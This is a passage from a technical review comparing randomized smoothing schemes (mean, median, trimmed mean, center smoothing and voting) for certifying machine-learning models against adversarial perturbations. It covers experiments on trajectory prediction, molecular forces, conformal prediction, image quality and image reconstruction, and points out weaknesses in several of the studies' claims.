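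This guarantee limits where the answer can fall, but an attack can still change the chance of each outcome a lot. At ε = 0.5σ, an attack could shift an even split between turning and waiting as far as 31–69 or 69–31, with every answer still inside a box. Figueiredo and colleagues note that the proof also requires the same clusters at the clean and the attacked input. Their algorithm forms the clusters from the input it receives, so a deployed system would need to fix them in advance. More clusters can also weaken the guarantee.

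They tested the method on L-GAP, a driving simulator dataset in which people decide whether to turn left in front of an oncoming car. For 200 inputs, they measured the Wasserstein distance between the smoothed predictions and the base model's noisy predictions, which is how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance was 4.70 for the plain average, 5.18 for ordinary trimmed smoothing and 3.80 for the clustered method, which is 27% lower than for trimmed smoothing. These distances measure how closely smoothing preserved the base model's predictions, not whether those predictions were right, although the abstract describes them as distances to the ground truth.

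In a second test on the same data, an automated car drove on whenever the model predicted with at least 95% probability that the other car would wait. Both cars went in 2.5% of cases with the clustered method, 7.5% with the plain average and 16.5% with trimmed smoothing. Figueiredo and colleagues attribute the difference to averaging, which often made the model assign a very high probability to one behaviour. But the measure favours caution, since a car that always waits would score 0%.

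The other benchmark was a simulated drone that could fly past obstacles through either of two gaps. Averaging the two options steered it into the obstacle between them. The paper states that clustering cut collisions by 90% compared with trimmed smoothing, but in the run it describes in detail, the reduction was 76%, from 41 crashes in 100 flights to 10. The unsmoothed controller crashed 36 times, slightly less often than with trimmed smoothing. Neither benchmark included center smoothing, which would also have avoided steering between the gaps.

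### Averaged trajectories under attack

Averaging does not always do harm when there are several possible paths. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) averaged 20 noisy predictions from two established models, Trajectron++ and ADAPT. Their data came from L-GAP and from rounD, a set of recordings of German roundabouts. The attacker altered a car's past path by up to 1 metre but kept it drivable.

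They added noise either to the recorded positions or to the controls, such as acceleration, from which they recalculated the path. The table gives the average prediction error in metres, with and without smoothing, for the settings they identify as consistently helpful under attack. Both settings use noise equivalent to σ = 0.25 metres.

| Model and dataset | Noise on | No attack | Attack of 0.25 m | Attack of 1 m |
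|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | positions | 0.47 → 0.47 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 2.06 → 2.02 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | positions | 0.12 → 0.34 | 4.99 → 1.41 | 6.34 → 2.71 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | controls | 1.17 → 1.16 | 1.87 → 1.51 | 2.95 → 1.43 |
| ADAPT, rounD | controls | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.75 → 0.57 |

Smoothing reduced the error under attack in every row, by amounts ranging from almost nothing to more than two thirds. The abstract says that this did not compromise accuracy without an attack, but Trajectron++'s error on unattacked rounD data nearly tripled, an exception noted later in the paper. Other settings did much worse. Position noise of 1 metre raised ADAPT's error on unattacked L-GAP data from 1.17 to 6.58 metres, and control noise of the same level doubled Trajectron++'s error under the smallest attack on rounD. Schumann and colleagues calculated no certificates. They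 chose the helpful settings from these same results, so a new dataset might need different ones.

Average error is also a poor way to detect predictions that fall between groups of likely outputs. If a car is equally likely to take either of two paths 10 metres apart, a prediction halfway between them is always wrong by 5 metres. A prediction that follows one of the paths is wrong by 0 or 10 metres, which also averages 5. Both predictions have the same average error, even though the car would never take the halfway path.

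### Symmetries that each scheme preserves

Many tasks have symmetries, meaning that a known change to the input calls for a known change to the output. If a molecule rotates, for example, the forces on its atoms should rotate with it. A model that follows this rule is called equivariant. Schuchardt and colleagues show that if the smoothed model is equivariant, a certificate for perturbations of size ε also covers any such perturbation followed by a rotation by any angle, with no extra computation. The same output bound holds after the output is rotated back.

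The smoothed model is equivariant if the base model, the noise and the smoothing scheme all respect the symmetry. Gaussian noise with the same σ in every coordinate looks the same after any rotation, reflection, shift or reordering, so equivariance usually depends on the smoothing scheme.

| Scheme | Changes to the output that it preserves |
|---|---|
| Any scheme that treats all parts alike but separately, including per-part voting | Reordering the parts |
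| Mean | Any affine map, including rotation, stretching and shifting |
| Coordinate-wise median | Scaling and shifting each coordinate, and reordering |
| Center | Any map that preserves distances, including rotation, reflection and shifting |

Applying an affine map to every output applies the same map to their mean, because the average of Ay + b is A times the average of y, plus b. Center smoothing has this property for distance-preserving maps, which leave the distance between every pair of outputs unchanged, so the same output remains the center. The coordinate-wise median lacks this property for rotations. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a median of (0, 0), which a rotation about the origin should leave in place. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the points are (0, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and their median is (0, 0.71).

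Voting is enough for classification because the label should not change under a symmetry. A three-dimensional scan of a chair should keep the label "chair" when its points are listed in a different order, even though the reordering can be a large change in Euclidean distance. Schuchardt and colleagues used voting with two point-cloud models that ignore the order, and their certificates cover every reordering.

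### Certifying molecular forces

Force predictions must rotate with the input, which rules out the coordinate-wise median. The mean meets this requirement, but the certificate available to Schuchardt and colleagues required known output limits, and forces have no obvious ones, so they chose center smoothing. The variance formula for vectors needs no such limits, and the largest variance in any direction stays the same under rotation, so the mean would now be a possible alternative.

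The experiment used MD17, which contains many arrangements of the atoms in eight molecules. The main base model, DimeNet++, was trained on 1,000 arrangements of each molecule and had average force errors of 0.19 to 0.74 kcal/mol/Å. With σ = 1 femtometre and perturbations of up to 2 femtometres, the average output bounds were 2 to 13 times smaller than these errors. The smoothed model never abstained, and certifying one arrangement took about 38 seconds.

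These perturbations are extremely small. A femtometre is a hundred-thousandth of an ångström, and neighbouring atoms are usually one or two ångströms apart. Schuchardt and colleagues mainly intend the guarantee for measurement errors and errors carried over from earlier steps of a simulation. The output bounds grow roughly in proportion to σ. If this holds from 1 to 100 femtometres, the largest noise level they tested, the bounds at 100 would be about 8 to 50 times the model's average error, for perturbations of only a few thousandths of an ångström.

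The results also depended on the base model. SphereNet predicted forces more accurately than SchNet, with errors of 0.45 to 1.4 compared with 0.51 to 1.89. But its average output bounds were 0.35 to 1.61, more than ten times SchNet's 0.04 to 0.12.

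## Experiments that compare the schemes directly

Few studies run two smoothing schemes on the same base model and inputs. In those that do, the schemes often use different confidence inequalities or guarantee different things, so a larger radius doesn't always mean a better summary.

### Mean and trimmed mean

Zhang and Frank tested their certificate for the mean against trimmed smoothing on three tasks: simple functions whose true radius they could compute, the rotation angle of handwritten digits, and the age of a person in a photograph. For each method, they tried several noise levels and reported the one with the largest average radius. For the functions and the photographs, they also tried dropping 35% or 49% of the outputs at each end. Dropping 49% did better every time. It leaves only the middle 2% of the outputs, which is close to taking the median.

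The first test used ten points on each function and 5,000 noisy copies of each point. Neither method certified a radius larger than the true one. The table gives the average certified radius.

| Function | Allowed change | Mean | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic bowl | 0.2 | 0.114 | 0.073 |
| | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.231 |
| Flat, then a rising line | 0.2 | 0.351 | 0.233 |
| | 0.5 | 0.603 | 0.489 |
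| Two plateaus joined by a narrow slope | 0.2 | 0.241 | 0.102 |
| | 0.5 | 0.448 | 0.186 |

The second test used 100 rotated digits from MNIST and allowed the predicted angle to change by 10 degrees. The third used 100 faces from UTKFace, a collection of photographs labelled with age, and allowed the predicted age to change by 6 years. Both outputs are bounded, so the certificate for the mean could use the bounds as well as the average and the variance. Zhang and Frank ran this certificate with and without the gradient.

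| Certificate | Digits, best σ | Digits, average radius | Faces, best σ | Faces, average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, no gradient | 0.06 | 0.090 | 0.75 | 1.651 |
| Mean, with gradient | 0.75 | 0.210 | 0.75 | 2.152 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.120 | 0.75 | 0.817 |

On the digits, the mean did better than trimmed smoothing only with the gradient, which allowed over twelve times as much noise. Its average radius was only 0.28σ, compared with 2σ for trimmed smoothing, but its σ was large enough to make the radius larger in absolute terms. Trimmed smoothing certified nothing at σ = 0.5 or above because too few noisy outputs stayed within the accepted range.

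The mean with the gradient also had higher certified accuracy. At a radius of 0.15, it gave a certified angle within 10 degrees of the true one for 95% of the digits, compared with 39% for trimmed smoothing and 2% for the mean without the gradient. The extra noise made its predictions somewhat less precise. Among the digits that each method certified at a radius of 0.05, the average error was 4.4 degrees for the mean with the gradient and 3.6 degrees for trimmed smoothing.

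On the faces, the mean did better on average, even without the gradient. Much of the gap probably comes from the 59 of the 100 faces on which trimmed smoothing certified nothing. On the other 41, its average radius was about 1.99, and on 24 of those its radius was larger than the radius for the mean.

Those failures may come more from where the accepted range is centered than from trimming. A radius of 1.99 at σ = 0.75 is about 2.7σ, which requires more than 99% of the noisy outputs to be in range. So on some faces nearly all the outputs were in range, and on most of the others fewer than about half were. This would be expected if the noisy predictions cluster tightly, but sometimes around an age other than the center of the range. The theorem for trimmed smoothing centers the range on the base model's output for the clean image, not on the smoothed answer.

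At σ = 0.75, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the noise hides most of a face. The certificate for the mean would give a large radius to a model that returned nearly the same age for every noisy picture, however wrong that age was. The average radius does not measure the accuracy of the smoothed ages, which Zhang and Frank report separately.

### Different guarantees and two broken certificates

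Zhang and Frank set a "success probability" of 0.9 for both methods, but the term means different things. For trimmed smoothing, it is the probability that the deployed model's answer stays in range after an attack, including the randomness of the final sample. For the mean, it is the confidence that the estimated variance and gradient give a valid certificate for the exact average. The deployed model returns a sample average, and the certificate doesn't cover its sampling error.

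Trimmed smoothing could offer a much stronger guarantee with only a slightly smaller radius. If the model uses 5,000 noisy copies and drops 49% at each end, raising the guarantee's probability from 0.9 to 0.999 reduces the radius by about 0.03σ.

Zhang and Frank also ran a gradient-based attack on the smoothed angle predictor at σ = 0.5. On 18 of the 100 digits, the attack found no harmful perturbation up to its size limit of 5. On the other 82, the smallest harmful perturbation it found was on average 3.4 times the certified radius. But on two of the 82, the attack succeeded inside the certified radius, in one case at 39% of that radius.

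They attribute the two failures to sampling error and point out that their 95% confidence level allows for 5% of certificates to fail. This is reasonable, but the attack may have missed other false certificates. The 5% is also 50 times the failure probability Cohen and colleagues used for voting. In the tests on functions and faces, Zhang and Frank used 5,000 copies, half the number at which they report their approximate confidence intervals to be accurate.

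Most importantly, the experiments omit the percentile certificate of Chiang and colleagues. Since the heaviest trimming always did best, the obvious next step was to test the median with this certificate, which doesn't need half of the outputs to be in range. If the noisy angles for a digit at σ = 0.75 follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 36 degrees, only about 22% of them lie within 10 degrees of the center, so trimmed smoothing certifies nothing. The percentile certificate still gives a radius of 0.28σ, or 0.21, which matches the average that Zhang and Frank report for the mean. The experiments therefore show that the mean did better than the trimmed certificate, but not that it would have done better than the median.

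### Percentiles and means in conformal prediction

Conformal prediction allows a closer comparison of percentiles and means. It returns the set of labels whose scores reach a cutoff. The cutoff is chosen using labelled calibration inputs so that the set contains the true label with a required probability, called the coverage. To keep this coverage under attack, the method must accept lower scores, which makes the sets larger. A smaller set with the same guarantee is more useful.

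The earlier method of Zargarbashi and colleagues averages each label's score over the noise and bounds the average using the whole distribution. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, replaced the average with a yes/no test for each noisy copy:

1. Choose a share p, such as 0.6.
2. Using the calibration inputs, find the highest threshold τ at which enough true labels have at least a share p of their noisy scores at or above τ.
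3. Use the shift bound to find the smallest share that could remain after an attack, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ).
4. For a new input, return every label with at least this reduced share of its noisy scores at or above τ.

Requiring 60% of the scores to reach τ is the same as requiring their 40th percentile to reach it, so the method is a form of percentile smoothing, close to the median. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the required share falls from 60% to about 40%. This one calculation applies to every input and label, whereas the averaging method needs a separate bound for each calibration input.

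Zargarbashi and Bojchevski tested both methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained networks, and on CoraML, a graph of linked research papers. The CoraML test randomly flipped the papers' attributes instead of adding Gaussian noise. In the main tests, they used 2,000 noisy copies of each input. They averaged the results over 100 randomly chosen calibration sets, usually of 100 to 250 inputs each.

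The percentile method returned smaller sets on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 it needed about 150 noisy copies to keep its sets small, while the averaging method's sets grew considerably with fewer than 2,000. On ImageNet, the averaging method returned all 1,000 labels when the required coverage was 90%, so the main comparison used 85%.

But most of the percentile method's advantage on ImageNet comes from sampling error. When Zargarbashi and Bojchevski left out the finite-sample correction, both methods returned sets of similar size. The correction greatly enlarged the averaging method's sets but barely affected the percentile method's.

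An example shows how this can happen. With 200 calibration images and 1,000 possible labels, the defender needs 1,200 confidence limits. If all of them must hold together with a failure probability of 0.001, each may fail with a probability of less than one in a million. Suppose a wrong label scores 0 on all 2,000 noisy copies:

| Method | What the defender must still allow for |
|---|---|
| Average, Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz margin | An average score of up to about 0.06 |
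| Percentile, Clopper–Pearson limit | About 0.7% of scores reaching τ |

The percentile method excludes the label because 0.7% is far below the required 40%. The averaging method includes it whenever the cutoff is below 0.06. Many wrong labels score close to 0, so a low cutoff includes nearly all of them.

The comparison therefore changes both the summary and the confidence inequality. Binomial limits at many thresholds would reduce the margin for the average, as they did for box coordinates, but this experiment did not include them. The experiment still shows that a summary that is easy to estimate can matter more than a slightly tighter bound when the defender has few samples and many labels.

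The percentile method also works with a classifier's raw scores, which are unbounded and which the averaging method cannot use. This did not help on CIFAR-10, where class probabilities gave smaller sets. The percentile method was also less sensitive to a mismatch between the noise levels used for training and smoothing.

### Mean, trimmed mean and median for image quality

In the *FS-IQA* experiments, Shumitskaya and colleagues applied the mean, trimmed mean and median to six image-quality models. Three score a picture on its own, and the other three compare it with an undamaged original. They tested each group on about 2,000 pictures, using 2,000 noisy copies of each picture.

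All three schemes had the same rank correlation with human ratings, to two decimal places, at every noise level:

| σ | Picture alone | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | −0.04 | 0.14 |

Running times hardly differed either. With a certificate, each scheme took 4.2 seconds per picture for the first group of models and 6.9 seconds for the second. Without one, the trimmed mean took about half a second longer than the other two, well within the variation between models. Each scheme runs the base model 2,000 times, so sorting or averaging the outputs adds negligible time.

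Shumitskaya and colleagues conclude that quality models don't need special protection from outliers because they already cope with noisy data. This is plausible, but correlation is a weak test of it. If a few high outputs raised the mean above the median by the same amount for every picture, the schemes would return different scores but could still have the same correlations in this table. At σ = 0.5, the scores from models that judge a picture on its own had lost nearly all correlation with human ratings, so there was little correlation for any scheme to preserve.

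The experiment also doesn't show which scheme has the tightest certificate, because Shumitskaya and colleagues plot certificate widths only for their own method, which adds noise to the features instead of the picture. The correlation depended far more on how the noise was handled than on which of the three schemes was used. At σ = 0.25, an ordinary denoiser raised the median's correlation from 0.38 to 0.74 for the first group of models, and a denoiser trained for quality scoring raised it to 0.80. Shumitskaya and colleagues' own method reached 0.91 with the same σ.

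### Center and mean for reconstructed images

Kumar and Goldstein compared center smoothing with averaging on the models that compress and restore small pictures or rebuild them from measurements. They measured changes in the output by Euclidean distance and kept ε = 2σ throughout. For the average, they used a bound that Adva Wolf derived in a 2019 project on medical image reconstruction:

(longest output + shortest output) × (2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1).

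At ε = 2σ, the second factor is about 0.68. The shortest possible output is a black picture, with length 0. The longest has every value at 1, so its length is the square root of the number of values. This length is 28 for an MNIST picture with 784 values and about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072. The average can therefore move by at most 19.04 on MNIST and 37.69 on CIFAR-10.

The certificates for center smoothing stayed below these limits at every perturbation size tested. This does not show that the center is more stable than the mean, because the two bounds use different information. Wolf's bound depends only on the possible range of outputs and the ratio ε/σ, so it is the same for every picture and doesn't shrink when the perturbation and the noise shrink in proportion. The certificate for the center is computed from the noisy outputs for one picture and is smaller when they lie close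 together. Kumar and Goldstein acknowledge this difference, calling the bound for the mean a global guarantee.

A fairer test would use a certificate for the mean that also depends on the picture, such as the later variance formula. At ε = 2σ, this formula limits the movement of the whole average to about 7.3 times the standard deviation of the outputs in their most variable direction. On MNIST, this limit is below 19.04 whenever that standard deviation is below 2.6.

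Which scheme would have the tighter bound depends on how the noisy pictures vary. If they follow a normal distribution along a single direction, the practical center certificate gives about 7.3 standard deviations, the same as the bound for the mean. If they vary independently in 100 directions, the center certificate gives more than 40, while the bound for the mean stays at 7.3. Rare but extreme reconstructions would favour the center, because they increase the variance without affecting the smallest ball. Kumar and Goldstein's results don't show which case is closest to their models.

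### Soft and hard votes inside an ensemble

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) compared soft and hard voting at an earlier stage, inside the base model. That model was an ensemble of ten networks with the same architecture but different random starting points. For each noisy copy, the ensemble either averaged the networks' raw scores (soft voting) or took a vote among their labels (hard voting). Ordinary majority voting then combined the ensemble's labels over all the noisy copies.

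The table gives the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25 and the percentage of images with a correct certified label at each radius. Consistency training encourages a network to produce the same output on different noisy copies of an image.

| Training | Within the ensemble | Average radius | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | Average scores | 0.541 | 83.4 | 70.6 | 55.4 | 42.0 |
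| Noise only | Vote | 0.529 | 83.8 | 69.4 | 53.2 | 40.6 |
| Consistency | Average scores | 0.583 | 76.8 | 70.4 | 60.4 | 51.6 |
| Consistency | Vote | 0.574 | 77.2 | 69.6 | 60.0 | 50.6 |

Averaging did slightly better at every radius above 0 and slightly worse at radius 0. Converting the raw scores to probabilities before averaging made almost no difference. The gaps in average radius, 0.012 and 0.009, are small but probably not due only to different starting points. In a separate test with smaller networks, the average radius of five-network ensembles had a standard deviation of only about 0.002 across starting points. Using an ensemble had a much larger effect. With noise-only training, going from one of those smaller networks to ten raised the average radius from 0.434 to 0.510.

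Averaging inside the ensemble does not weaken the certificate, because the outer vote over the noise still produces labels that the defender can count and bound with Clopper–Pearson. Averaging over the noise would lose that advantage. Horváth and colleagues did not test it, so their results don't show that it would do better than voting.

### Comparisons made and missing

The table shows which pairs of schemes researchers have compared. "None found" means no test turned up in the literature, though one may exist.

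| Pair | Task and study | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| Voting and mean | Image labels, Horváth and colleagues, only inside the base model | Certified radius and accuracy |
| Voting and median | Image quality, Gushchin and colleagues | Score change under attack, correlation with ratings |
| Voting and center | Segmentation, *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* | Certificates for whole label maps |
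| Voting and trimmed mean | None found | |
| Mean and median | Image quality, Shumitskaya and colleagues | Correlation with ratings, running time |
| Mean and a percentile near the median | Conformal prediction, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski | Size of certified label sets |
| Mean and trimmed mean | Functions, angles and ages, Zhang and Frank | Certified radius |
| | Driving and drone simulations, Figueiredo and colleagues | Match with the base model's predictions, collisions |
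| Mean and center | Image reconstruction, Kumar and Goldstein | Output bound, with only a global bound for the mean |
| Median and trimmed mean | Image quality, Shumitskaya and colleagues | Correlation with ratings, running time |
| Median and center | None found | |
| Trimmed mean and center | None found | |
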